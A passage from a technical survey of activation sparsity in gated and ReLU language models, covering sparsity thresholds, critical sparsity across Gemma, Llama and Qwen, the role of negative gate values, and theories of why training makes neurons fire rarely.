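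Neuron contributions in Llama 2 also grow in magnitude with depth. A single threshold $\epsilon$ for the whole model would therefore tend to make early layers look sparser than late ones, even if neurons could be removed equally easily from both. This is a good reason to adapt the threshold to each layer.

The measure is also useful for ReLU models. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of negligible neurons in these models is well above the share of exact zeros, because many non-zero values are tiny. By this standard, the percentages of zeros in T5 and OPT understate how many of their neurons contribute little.

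### Top-p and what a model can do without

Szatkowski and colleagues use a rule called top-p, which needs no search for a threshold. For each token, it keeps the largest activations in a layer by absolute value until they make up at least a fraction $p$ of the sum of all absolute values in the layer, and sets the rest to zero.

If $p = 0.9$ and six neurons have absolute values 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 8, so the kept values must add up to at least 7.2. The largest three add up to only 7. Adding the fourth brings the sum to 7.5, so the rule keeps four neurons and zeroes two, for a sparsity of 33%.

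Whether a neuron counts as active under this rule depends on the other neurons. If the first value were 40 instead of 4, the total would be 44, and that neuron alone would exceed the required 39.6. Sparsity would jump to 83%, and the neuron with a value of 2 would become inactive even though its value hadn't changed. In practice, Szatkowski and colleagues saw unusually high sparsity in the gates of a few Gemma 3 27B layers, which they attribute to "massive activations", single values so large that the others are negligible by comparison. Top-p also ignores the lengths of the output vectors, so the rescaling that moved neuron D past the fixed threshold can change which neurons it keeps.

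To find out how much sparsity a model tolerates, the researchers applied top-p in every layer at once, tried a range of values of $p$, and recorded the average accuracy on nine benchmark tasks. Critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which the model retains at least 99% of its original accuracy, so a model that scored 70% could fall to 69.3%. The experiment required no retraining and covered thirteen base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests.

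| Model | Neurons per layer | Neuron values, base model | Neuron values, instruction-tuned | Gate only, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 50.0% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | 78.8% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 84.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44.4% | 45.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 49.6% | 58.1% | 25.5% |
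| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | 62.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5% | 43.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8,960 | 50.5% | 52.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11,008 | 71.2% | 59.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18,944 | 61.0% | 60.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13,824 | 71.7% | 69.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | 68.8% | 40.2% |

Larger models generally tolerate having more of their activations set to zero. The trend is consistent in Gemma 3 and slight in Llama. It is uneven in Qwen2.5, where the 3B base model tolerates ten percentage points more zeros than the 7B. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute this to the irregular way Qwen's width and depth grow with model size. That can't be the whole explanation, because instruction tuning removes the gap between the 3B and 7B models without changing their architecture.

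As in the T5 models of different widths, a lower share of active neurons doesn't mean fewer active neurons. At critical sparsity, the base Gemma 3 27B keeps a smaller share of its neurons than the 1B but more neurons per layer, about 5,570 compared with about 3,440.

The last column bears on how to define an active neuron. It gives results for ranking neurons by the size of the gate alone, after SiLU or GELU. The models tolerated far fewer zeros this way than when neurons were ranked by their full values, and the smallest Gemma tolerated less than half as many. Evidently, some neurons with a small gate have a linear term large enough to compensate. Ranking by the linear term alone worked no better. In Gemma 3 27B, it allowed 42% zeros, compared with 74% for the full values. Zeroing entries of the layer's input allowed 51%.

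Critical sparsity also depends on the task. Models tend to tolerate more zeros on tasks where they are more accurate, but Szatkowski and colleagues found no consistent ordering. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by refining a whole passage over many steps, the tolerated share of zeros ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, to 83% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. An average over nine tasks can therefore hide a task on which the same sparsity substantially lowers accuracy.

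The choice between similar rules seems to matter less. Keeping a fixed number of the largest values gave nearly the same curves as keeping a fixed fraction of the total, while keeping values above a fraction of the maximum did worse in some settings. Llama 3.1 8B tolerates 52% zeros, whereas Zhang and colleagues could drop about 70% of neurons in Llama 2 7B for the same loss. This difference is harder to explain because the two studies used different models, benchmarks and ways of ranking neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound, since rules tailored to each layer might allow more zeros.

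Critical sparsity measures how many neurons a model can do without on a typical token. Like an activation ratio, it doesn't show whether they are the same neurons each time, so none of these percentages is an activation density. To get densities, one would record which neurons the rule keeps on each token, then calculate the share of tokens on which it keeps each neuron.

### Negative values that a model relies on

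Counting neurons with a negative gate as inactive would be harmless if their small outputs made no difference. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B by setting negative gate inputs to zero and leaving positive ones unchanged.

Kong and colleagues chose which neurons to alter by looking at the distribution of each neuron's gate inputs. Over many tokens, most neurons' gate inputs roughly follow a normal distribution. For each neuron, they measured the Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution, which reflects how much of the neuron's distribution would have to move, and how far, to become normal. Neurons with a high distance tend to produce very different outputs for nearly identical inputs, and in models with SiLU or GELU, the unusual part of their distribution lies mostly below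 zero.

Removing the negative inputs of the top 2% of these neurons in each layer doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in Llama and Mistral. In Qwen, this took 5%. Altering the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. In Llama, altering the top 1% did as much damage as altering about 40% of all neurons, starting with those whose distributions were closest to a bell curve. The equivalent figure was about 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

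Two grammar benchmarks check whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an almost identical ungrammatical one. Scores on these fell sharply when the researchers altered the top 1%, but stayed mostly intact when they altered the much larger control group. On eight other benchmarks, which included science questions and common sense, Llama's errors rose more when they altered the control group (about 11 percentage points on average) than when they altered the top 1% (about 4).

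This is strong evidence against treating a neuron with a negative gate as inactive in general. The control group matters as much as the grammar result, because its neurons were not unusual, yet their negative values together accounted for 11 points of accuracy. The sign rule probably loses little for a single neuron chosen at random, but applying it to a whole layer discards values that the model uses.

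A mildly negative gate can also reverse what a neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights of twelve gated models and identified neurons that strengthen whatever their linear term detects when the gate detects a certain context. In their example, the linear term responds when the model predicts "review" as the next word, and the gate responds when the model predicts a verb. If the model predicts a verb, the neuron pushes the prediction further toward "review". If the model weakly predicts something other than a verb, the gate is slightly negative and the neuron pushes the prediction away from "review".

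### Four combinations of signs

The gate input and the linear term can each be positive or negative, so a gated neuron has four possible sign combinations. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that collects text examples for each combination separately. They ran OLMo-7B, an open model with SwiGLU layers, on more than 20 million tokens of the kind of text it was trained on and recorded how often each combination occurred in each neuron.

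One neuron in the model's last layer shows why this is worth doing. Its output vector points toward the token "again", and both sets of its input weights point away from that token.

| Gate input | Linear term | Value | Texts with the strongest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | no obvious pattern |
| positive | negative | negative | next word is often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
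| negative | positive | negative, limited by the gate | no obvious pattern |
| negative | negative | positive, limited by the gate | "again" is the next word or a plausible one |

The last combination explains the weights. When "again" is already a likely next word, both inputs are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron makes "again" even more likely. The strongest examples include the word "once", as in "once again". But SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so these values are much smaller than those with a positive gate. A researcher who ranked texts by the neuron's value would therefore see only the unintelligible examples from the top row. The sign rule would also count the neuron as inactive on the tokens where its function is clear.

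This is one neuron, chosen because it was instructive, so it doesn't show how many others behave this way. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that a neuron's strongest activations are also its most meaningful.

### Language neurons that a yes-or-no count misses

To find language-specific neurons in multilingual models, researchers commonly count how often each neuron's gate is positive on text in each language and select the neurons that are positive mostly in one. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full distributions of gate values. For each neuron and each pair of languages, it measures how much the two distributions overlap, from 0 (no shared range) to 1 (identical). A neuron is specific to English if its values on English text barely overlap with its values on any other language, regardless of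 whether those values are positive.

The difference was largest for English in Llama 3.1 8B. The study replaced the gate values of the supposed English neurons with their average on the other six languages and measured how much worse the model became at predicting English. Replacing the values of neurons chosen by two versions of the yes-or-no count caused no measurable damage. For neurons chosen by overlap, the replacement raised the average error per token (the negative log-probability of the correct token) by 1.47 on Wikipedia text and 1.87 on a translation benchmark. Some of these English neurons act only through negative gate values, which the count does not register.

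The count can also fail when every value is positive. If a neuron's gate stays near 1 on French and near 3 on Japanese, its values distinguish the two languages perfectly, yet its density is 100% on both. No single threshold fixes this for all neurons. Comparing distributions didn't fully solve the problem either, because it found hardly any neurons that affected only Chinese, and most of the Chinese-related neurons were shared with other languages, mainly Japanese.

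### Neurons that are active almost everywhere

Unlike rare neurons, a few neurons are active on most tokens. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes seven neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that were each active on between 79% and 91% of 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh counted a neuron as active when the absolute value of its GELU output exceeded 0.1.

Collecting texts that activate such a neuron is nearly pointless, since almost any text will do. The tokens on which it is inactive are more informative. One of the seven is active on 88.4% of tokens, including words like "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause, and tends to be inactive at clause boundaries. Learning that this neuron is active on a token gives $\log_2(1/0.884)$, or 0.18 bits of information, while learning that it is inactive gives 3.1 bits. Another of the seven is active on dates, names and currency signs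 and mostly inactive on "natural" and "social".

Balogh also counted how many of the seven neurons were active on each token and compared this with the layer's effect on the probability of the next token. The layer lowered that probability by 0.02 on average when all seven were active, which happened on 38% of tokens, and raised it by 0.19 when all seven were silent. They were all silent on only 206 of about 205,000 tokens, many of which were paragraph breaks or unusual word fragments. The neurons' activity thus indicates where the layer is most useful, though Balogh doesn't claim that the neurons cause the effect.

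These rates call for some caution because the threshold counts mildly negative neurons as active. GELU's output is below −0.1 for every pre-activation between roughly −1.5 and −0.25. If a neuron's pre-activations followed a standard normal distribution, it would count as active on about three-quarters of tokens, compared with half under the sign rule. Densities of 79% to 91% are therefore less unusual than they look. Balogh reports that the pattern linking these neurons to the rest of the layer persisted at thresholds up to 1.0, which no negative GELU output can reach in magnitude, but a higher threshold would still give lower densities. The study is also a preprint about a single layer of one small model.

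Independent evidence suggests that neurons that are active very often are a distinct type. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that almost all such neurons have input weights and output vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions, so they subtract some of what they detect in the residual stream. The paper lists this among its unexplained findings. ReLU models also have frequently active neurons. In Wild and Anderson's model, a small group in the first layer was active on about 95% of tokens.

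### How many gated neurons are usually off

Density measurements for individual gated neurons are scarce. A forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, gives figures for all 239,616 neurons of Gemma 2 2B, but they are rough. According to its text, neurons exceed an unstated threshold on 10–25% of tokens, while its table gives a mean density of 9.5% with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The post describes the work as exploratory, the product of about 20 hours.

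A bigger problem is that the experiment used only a handful of short prompts. One of them, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", has nine tokens including the start marker, so the lowest nonzero density measurable on it is 1/9, or about 11%. A neuron that is active once in 10,000 tokens would almost certainly appear inactive on such a prompt, and if it did activate, its measured density would be at least 11%. The figures are therefore compatible with a model full of moderately active neurons, but they can't rule out a large number of rarely active ones.

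One comparison in the post doesn't depend on exact densities. It ranks neurons by their estimated influence on whether the model answered "Austin" or "Sacramento". The top 100 had much sharper peaks than the average neuron and a slightly higher mean density, at 12.1%, so in this small test the most influential neurons were not the ones with the lowest density.

Better data should be easy to obtain from the counts behind GLUScope, which cover every neuron of OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens, about as much text as Voita and colleagues used to find silent neurons in OPT. The counts record only the signs of activations, so the resulting densities would rely on the sign rule and have its faults. Whether gated models contain truly silent neurons is a separate question that depends on what happens to neurons during training.

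The claim that most neurons are off on any given token holds only in a weaker form for current models. It is literally true of ReLU models, where typically more than 90% of values are zero. In gated models, practically every neuron adds something on every token. Larger gated models can lose 60% to 75% of their neurons' values with a 1% drop in accuracy, and over 80% in the best case, but Llama 3.2 1B can lose less than half. There is almost no direct evidence for or against the further claim that a typical gated neuron is active on very few tokens.

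### Converting a gated model to ReLU

Some engineers avoid having to choose a threshold by changing the model so that it produces exact zeros. *ReLU Strikes Back*, the 2023 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues that measured how OPT reuses its neurons, also proposed replacing the smooth activation function in a trained model with ReLU and then training the model further. Kong and colleagues' experiment suggests why the further training is needed. Setting negative gate inputs to zero in 1% of neurons had serious effects, and switching to ReLU does this in every neuron, so the model has to learn to work without those values.

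According to Szatkowski and colleagues, methods of this kind often need additional training and risk lowering the model's quality. They cite two successors from 2024, ProSparse and Turbo Sparse, which also adapt existing models. The alternative is to train a model with a ReLU variant from the start. Zhang and colleagues trained models of the same size with the same recipe and found that gated ReLU and squared ReLU performed about as well as SwiGLU. With squared ReLU, close to 90% of neurons could be inactive at a loss of less than 0.1%. Google has since built layers designed for sparse activation into Gemma 3n.

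Methods that exploit sparse activations have brought moderate gains in speed. Szatkowski and colleagues put them at 1.3 to 1.5 times, compared with up to four times for speculative decoding, in which a faster process drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. This may be partly why most developers have kept their smooth gates.

Conversion doesn't make interpretability much easier either. Densities are easy to count in the converted model because it has exact zeros, but further training has changed its weights, and it lacks the negative values that the original used. A neuron that is inactive in the converted model may well have affected the original's output.

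## Why working neurons fire on few inputs

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why training lowers the activation ratio of ReLU layers from about 50% to a few percent. First, activations may shrink because they mostly add error to the output at the start of training. Second, the randomness of training may lead a model toward weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss (the error that training minimises), and having few active neurons is one way to achieve this. Third, neurons may respond to patterns that are rare in text. These explanations cover only neurons that can still activate, and neurons that stop working during training need a separate explanation.

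### Random activations add error, so training lowers them

Li and colleagues proved a result about a network whose last two steps are a ReLU and a matrix of output vectors. Let neuron $i$ have pre-activation $z_i$, value $a_i = \text{ReLU}(z_i)$ and output vector $v_i$, so that the network's output is $f = \sum_i a_i v_i$. The target is $y$ and the loss is the squared error $\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f - y \rVert^2$. If neuron $i$ is active, the gradient of the loss with respect to its pre-activation is

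$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = (f - y)\cdot v_i = \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(v_j \cdot v_i) + a_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2 - y \cdot v_i$$

Before training, the output vectors are random. They average to zero, have no correlation with one another and don't depend on the target. Averaged over these random vectors, the first and last terms are therefore zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\right] = a_i\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i \rVert^2 > 0$$

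A neuron's random output vector is as likely to push the output away from the target as toward it, but the squared error also grows with the size of the neuron's contribution, whatever its direction. Gradient descent therefore lowers the pre-activation of every active neuron on average.

For example, suppose a neuron has value 1 and its output vector is (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.6, −0.8) with equal probability. The other neurons add up to (0.5, 0) and the target is (3, 0). The gradient is −0.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, for an average of 1. Training makes the neuron more active if its output vector points toward the target, and reduces its activity by a larger amount if the vector points away.

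When a ReLU neuron is inactive on a token, its gradient is zero, so that token doesn't update the neuron's weights. The neuron can become active on that token again only if other tokens change its weights or earlier layers change its input.

Li and colleagues proved that the expected gradient is also positive for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. But the result holds only at initialisation, because after one update the output vectors depend on the targets and the term $y \cdot v_i$ no longer averages to zero. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) add in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* that the result covers only the last layer, whereas Transformers are sparse at every depth.

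Measurements suggest that the decline continues well beyond the first step. Li and colleagues found that the mean pre-activation in BERT started at zero and quickly became negative. In T5, the activation ratio kept falling for some time early in training, then stayed fairly stable to the end. Versions of BERT with GELU or the sigmoid function had similar pre-activations to the ReLU version. With tanh, the activations were not sparse and accuracy was worse. The lack of sparsity fits the calculation, because tanh is negative for negative inputs and zero only at zero, so shrinking an activation means moving the pre-activation toward zero, not below it.

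The calculation extends to the gated neurons of most current models. If the gate input is $z$ and the linear term is $u$, the expected gradient with respect to $z$ is $\mathbb{E}\lVert v \rVert^2\, u^2\, \text{SiLU}(z)\,\text{SiLU}'(z)$. At $z = 1$, the product of the two SiLU factors is 0.68, so training lowers the gate input. At $z = -1$, the product is −0.02, so training raises the gate input, but much more weakly. Training can also shrink the neuron's value by shrinking $u$, which doesn't change the gate's sign. The argument therefore predicts smaller values in gated models at the start of training, but it gives less reason than in the ReLU case to expect a large majority of gates to be negative.

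### Sparsity without meaningful data

If sparsity came from structure in the training data, removing that structure should remove the sparsity. Li and colleagues tested this with a ReLU vision transformer, an image classifier with the same kind of feed-forward layers as a language model. Trained normally on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled images, the model had an average activation ratio of 6.3%. They then retrained it on three artificial datasets.

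| Training data | What the model could no longer use | Activation ratio after training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images with random labels | any link between image and label | below 10% in every layer |
| Images made of random pixels | any structure in the images | below 10% in every layer |
| A new random image and label every time | any training example seen before | about 10–20% in the fifth to eighth layers, lower than normal in the first four |

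Sparsity appeared even with random labels and random pixels, so it doesn't require meaningful labels or natural images. The experiment with unlimited data tests whether sparsity arises because large models have more than enough capacity to fit their training set. No model can fit random labels that never repeat, but the activation ratio still fell far below 50%.

The random-pixel experiment is limited evidence against rare patterns, because the model saw the same random images repeatedly and could memorise them. A neuron that responded to a few memorised images would be active very rarely. Only the experiment with unlimited data rules out memorisation, and the middle layers in that experiment were considerably denser than normal. Training alone thus seems to account for most of the fall from 50%, while the content of the data can move the ratio by several percentage points in either direction.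 All of these experiments used images, so they don't show how large either effect is in a language model.

Li and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with between 32 and 131,072 neurons. On unlimited random data, almost no neurons were active by the end of training, as expected from the gradient argument, since the labels stay independent of the weights throughout. On a fixed set of random images and labels, the share of active neurons peaked near the smallest width at which the network could fit the data. Apparently, more of a network's neurons stay active when it needs all its capacity.

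Training from random weights is not always enough to make activations sparse. MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention, has feed-forward layers that combine information across different parts of the image. After training, more than 50% of the activations in these layers were non-zero. Li and colleagues suspect that the layers, with 384 neurons, are too narrow to become sparse.

### Fewer active neurons make the loss less sensitive to the weights

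A second group of explanations starts from the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Researchers have found that training on small random batches tends to end in flat minima, because the noise in the updates drives the weights out of sharp ones.

A network with one output number shows what this has to do with active neurons. Let the output be $f(x) = \sum_j c_j\,\text{ReLU}(k_j \cdot x)$, where $c_j$ is the output weight of neuron $j$ and $a_j$ is its value, and let the error be $r = f(x) - y$. The squared length of the gradient of the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$, taken over all the weights, is

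$$r^2 \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \left( a_j^2 + c_j^2 \lVert x \rVert^2 \right)$$

This quantity measures how strongly a small change to the weights can affect the loss on this example. Only active neurons add to it, each by a positive amount. Making neurons inactive therefore reduces the sensitivity, but so would smaller errors, smaller output weights or smaller inputs. Any explanation based on flatness has to show why training would reduce the number of active neurons rather than the size of the errors, output weights or inputs.

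Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima, allows a direct test of whether seeking flatness can cause sparsity. Each update first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient at that point. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found that SAM eliminated a significant number of activations in a two-layer ReLU network, and they support the result with a theoretical argument. The same effect can occur in deep networks, but they describe the mechanism there as more complex, especially with attention layers. The experiment shows that seeking flatness can cause sparsity. Because standard training does not use SAM, the experiment does not show that this happens in ordinary models.

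Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) argue in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a few random examples, has a similar effect.

1. Updating on one random example is mathematically equivalent to updating on the whole training set with random noise added to the labels. The size of this noise depends on the current loss.
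2. With large steps, the weights jump back and forth across a valley in the landscape. The loss stops falling for a while, so the noise stays strong.
3. The noise in each weight is proportional to how much the network's outputs on the training set depend on that weight. Noise of this kind tends to shrink the quantity it is proportional to. For example, a number that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of its original value.
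4. The outputs depend on a ReLU neuron's input weights only on examples where the neuron is active. Shrinking this dependence therefore favours neurons that are active on few examples, unless the network needs them to fit the data.

Step 4 has been proved only for diagonal linear networks, which have no ReLU and multiply each input by two weights. For ReLU networks, it is a conjecture. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on DenseNet, an image classifier, without adding a penalty on the weights. In a late layer, 50–60% of distinct neurons were typically active after training with small steps, compared with 10–20% after training with larger steps.

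These percentages count neurons whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 as one, so they differ from ordinary activation ratios, and some of the drop may come from neurons becoming alike. The networks trained with small steps were also much less accurate, with a test error of 60% instead of 35% on one dataset, so the comparison is partly between a poor model and a good one. Wild and Anderson's runs with different learning rates offer mixed support, since their model's first layer used the fewest neurons at the middle rate, not the highest.

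### From shallow networks to Transformers

Peng and colleagues' 2023 paper extends the argument to deep networks. A small change to an early layer's weights changes the input to later layers. At a flat minimum, such a change barely affects the loss, so the later layers must tolerate small disturbances to their input. A neuron passes on a disturbance in proportion to the slope of its activation function at the current pre-activation. An inactive ReLU neuron has a slope of zero, so it blocks the disturbance completely. Later layers with more inactive neurons therefore tolerate disturbances better.

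The paper assumes, following earlier work, that training reduces the total curvature of the loss (the trace of its matrix of second derivatives). It also has to rule out other ways a network could become tolerant of disturbances. Layers could have smaller weights, but other researchers have found that weights tend to grow during training. Disturbances could also fall in directions where a layer's weights have little effect. As evidence against this, Peng and colleagues report that in a vision transformer and T5, most of the non-zero eigenvalues that measure this effect differed by a factor of at most 100 for most of training, though that still allows considerable differences between directions.

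In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026), Peng, Zhang and colleagues replaced this chain of bounds with an exact equation. The gradient with respect to a ReLU neuron's input weights is $g_j x$ if the neuron is active, where $g_j$ is the gradient with respect to its value, and zero if it isn't. Adding up the squared lengths over a layer and dividing by the average contribution of an active neuron gives the number of active neurons. For a network that processes one token at a time, the average over training examples is

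$$\mathbb{E}[\text{active neurons}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{squared gradient length of the input weights}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x \rVert^2 g_j^2 \mid \text{neuron } j \text{ active}\right]}$$

If the squared length is 24 and an active neuron contributes 2 on average, 12 neurons are active. The paper calls the numerator "augmented flatness" because, for cross-entropy, it equals a sum of curvature measures. For Transformers, which apply the same weights to many tokens, the numerator is defined for an imaginary network with a separate copy of each feed-forward layer's weights for every token.

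This equation holds for a ReLU network at every stage, including before training, so it can't explain by itself why activations become sparse. The explanation has to come from how its numerator and denominator change. Peng and colleagues measured both in a vision transformer with ReLU as it trained on two image datasets. The numerator rose, meaning the loss became *less* flat by this measure, but the denominator rose faster. The network therefore became sparser because each active neuron's contribution to the gradient grew. This seriously weakens the claim that flatness causes sparsity in ordinary training.

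Late in training on ImageNet-1K, the larger of the two datasets, the network became less sparse again. Peng and colleagues suggest that LayerNorm's scaling parameters had shrunk, which made the inputs $x$ smaller and slowed the growth of the denominator. They then added more noise to the feed-forward inputs, kept LayerNorm's scale above a minimum and changed the activation function. Together, these changes improved sparsity at inference by at least 36% relative to unmodified models, on both images and text. This combined figure doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

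Peng and colleagues tested whether training favors small activations or small slopes, which coincide in ReLU. They built activation functions with a flat stretch at a value of 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero. If training simply reduces the size of activations, pre-activations should gather where the function crosses zero. But in most feed-forward blocks, at least 70% of pre-activations ended up on the flat stretch, where activations are large.

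The result is evidence for a tendency toward zero slope and against a general tendency toward small activations. It may not reflect a tendency toward flat minima, because a pre-activation that reaches a flat part of the activation function receives no gradient on that input and may get stuck there. The experiment also used a small image dataset and an added component that strengthened the effect.

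Comparing training algorithms is another way to test whether flatness causes sparsity. Peng and colleagues (2023) note that Adam, the usual choice for Transformers, leaves sharp minima more slowly than SGD. If flatness causes sparsity, Adam should therefore produce more active neurons. Li and colleagues compared the two algorithms on ResNet image classifiers and found that Adam produced fewer active neurons in some layers, with little difference in the rest. The two runs used different learning rates, so the evidence is limited, but it doesn't support the simplest form of the flatness explanation.

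### Neurons that detect a single word

Neither kind of argument about training explains which tokens a neuron remains active on. For some neurons in OPT, the answer is a single word. Voita and colleagues searched the lower half of each model for token detectors, neurons that activate on certain tokens regardless of the text before them. A neuron had to meet three criteria:

- One to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
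- Of these tokens, only those on which it is active at least 95% of the time count as detected.
- The detected tokens together still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such neurons. Each usually detects variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter, or "he", "him" and "himself". Each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers do not. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. Larger models have more of these neurons, and more neurons that respond to particular sequences of two or three tokens.

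The criteria require a token detector's activation density to be close to the frequency of the tokens it detects. If those tokens make up a share $F$ of the text, the density must lie between $0.95F$ and $F/0.95$. A detector for a word that makes up one in 10,000 tokens therefore activates on about 0.01% of tokens.

Over 80% of these neurons have an output vector that points away from the tokens that activate them. The "weather" neuron, for example, promotes "patterns" and "conditions" as next words and suppresses "weather" itself. The residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, so Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons remove information about the current token. This helps when the token is present but would mostly add error on other tokens. Training would tend to reduce that error, which may explain why the neurons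 are inactive there.

The explanations are therefore compatible for these neurons. Training lowers activations that don't help, and the data determine where an activation helps. But token detectors make up only about 0.2% of OPT-66B's roughly 2.4 million neurons, too few to explain the low average density of a whole layer.

Voita and colleagues propose a broader version of the idea, in which early layers mostly represent simple patterns such as words. There are few enough of these that a large model can give many of them their own neurons. Later layers, they suggest, represent meanings, which far outnumber the available neurons, so each neuron has to represent several and is active more often. This fits the OPT models, where neurons in early layers have the lowest densities, but not Wild and Anderson's six-layer model, where the non-silent neurons in the first layer have the highest mean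 density.

### A rarely active neuron can have many meanings

A neuron with low density, like a token detector, may still respond to more than one thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data in which they knew every underlying pattern, or "feature". When the patterns were rare enough, the networks represented more of them than they had dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Each pattern gets its own direction, but the directions overlap, so a single neuron can take part in representing many patterns.

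Sharing a neuron between two patterns causes errors when both are present, because the neuron's activation alone doesn't show which pattern caused it. If both patterns are rare, they seldom occur together, so the model gains more from representing an extra pattern than it loses from the occasional errors.

Suppose a neuron is active whenever at least one of 100 independent patterns is present, and each pattern is present on one token in 10,000. The neuron's density is

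$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{100} \approx 0.995\%$$

Exactly one of the 100 patterns is present on 99.5% of the tokens that activate the neuron, so there is almost no confusion between them. A neuron with a single, more common meaning or one with 1,000 even rarer meanings would be active on practically the same fraction of tokens.

| Patterns the neuron responds to | Frequency of each pattern | Density of the neuron |
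|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 tokens | 1.000% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 tokens | 0.996% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 tokens | 0.995% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 tokens | 0.995% |

Patterns in real text are not independent, so the neuron's density could be anywhere from 0.01%, if the 100 patterns always occurred together, to 1%, if they never did. Even a density of 0.01% doesn't prove that a neuron responds to only one pattern, since it could respond to 100 patterns that each occur once in a million tokens. To show that a neuron detects one word, Voita and colleagues had to check which tokens activated it as well as how often it was active.

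### Predictions about model size and training data

Wider layers have lower activation ratios, and how much lower depends partly on how many patterns the model represents. If a layer doubled in width and the model represented the same patterns in the same way, the same number of neurons would be active on a typical token and the ratio would halve. In T5, the number of active neurons rose with width, so the extra neurons must have changed what the model represented or how many neurons it used for each pattern.

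In the gated models that Szatkowski and colleagues studied, larger models tolerated more zeros, and their activations had a lower effective rank relative to the layer's width. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the activations substantially use. Szatkowski and colleagues interpret the decline as greater redundancy, which one would expect if the number of neurons grows faster than the variety of what they represent. Li and colleagues' theorem makes no prediction about width, because it gives a positive expected gradient for an active neuron in a layer of any size.

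The amount of training data should also help to distinguish between the three explanations. According to Szatkowski and colleagues, Luo and colleagues (2024) derived scaling laws that relate activation sparsity to the size of the pretraining dataset. None of the explanations yields such a law by itself. The theorem covers only the first update, so it can't predict how sparsity changes as training continues on more text. The equation for active neurons allows their number to rise or fall, depending on which of its two quantities grows faster. The late loss of sparsity on ImageNet-1K shows that the direction can change within one training run.

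Training on more text also exposes a model to more rare patterns. Average density should fall if these patterns get their own neurons, and rise if they are added to neurons that already respond to other patterns. In Li and colleagues' vision transformers, training on about ten times as many images and 21 times as many classes made little difference to sparsity.

Comparing activation functions over a long training run would be more informative. A ReLU neuron that becomes inactive on a token gets no gradient from that token and can stay inactive, while a neuron with a SiLU gate nearly always gets some gradient. If zero slope keeps neurons inactive, ReLU models should stay sparse as training data increases, and SiLU models should do so less reliably. If neurons are inactive because the patterns they respond to are rare, sparsity should follow similar trends in both kinds of model, since they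 learn from the same text.

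## Neurons that never activate on a dataset

Researchers who run a model on a large body of text often find neurons that never activate. Many papers call these neurons "dead", which can mean three different things.

| Claim about the neuron | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It did not activate on the text tried | A count over a stated dataset | A detector of Finnish words, tested on English |
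| It cannot activate | A proof that covers every possible input | A neuron with a bias so negative that no input outweighs it |
| It activates but has no appreciable effect | A measurement of what changes without it | A neuron whose output vector is zero |

A neuron that never activates on one dataset may still activate on other text, unless it cannot activate at all. A neuron may also be active on half of all tokens and still have no effect. With ReLU, a neuron that cannot activate has no effect, because it always adds exactly zero to the residual stream. This isn't true of gated neurons, because a gate that is negative on every token can still let through values that the model uses.

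### Silent neurons in OPT and other models

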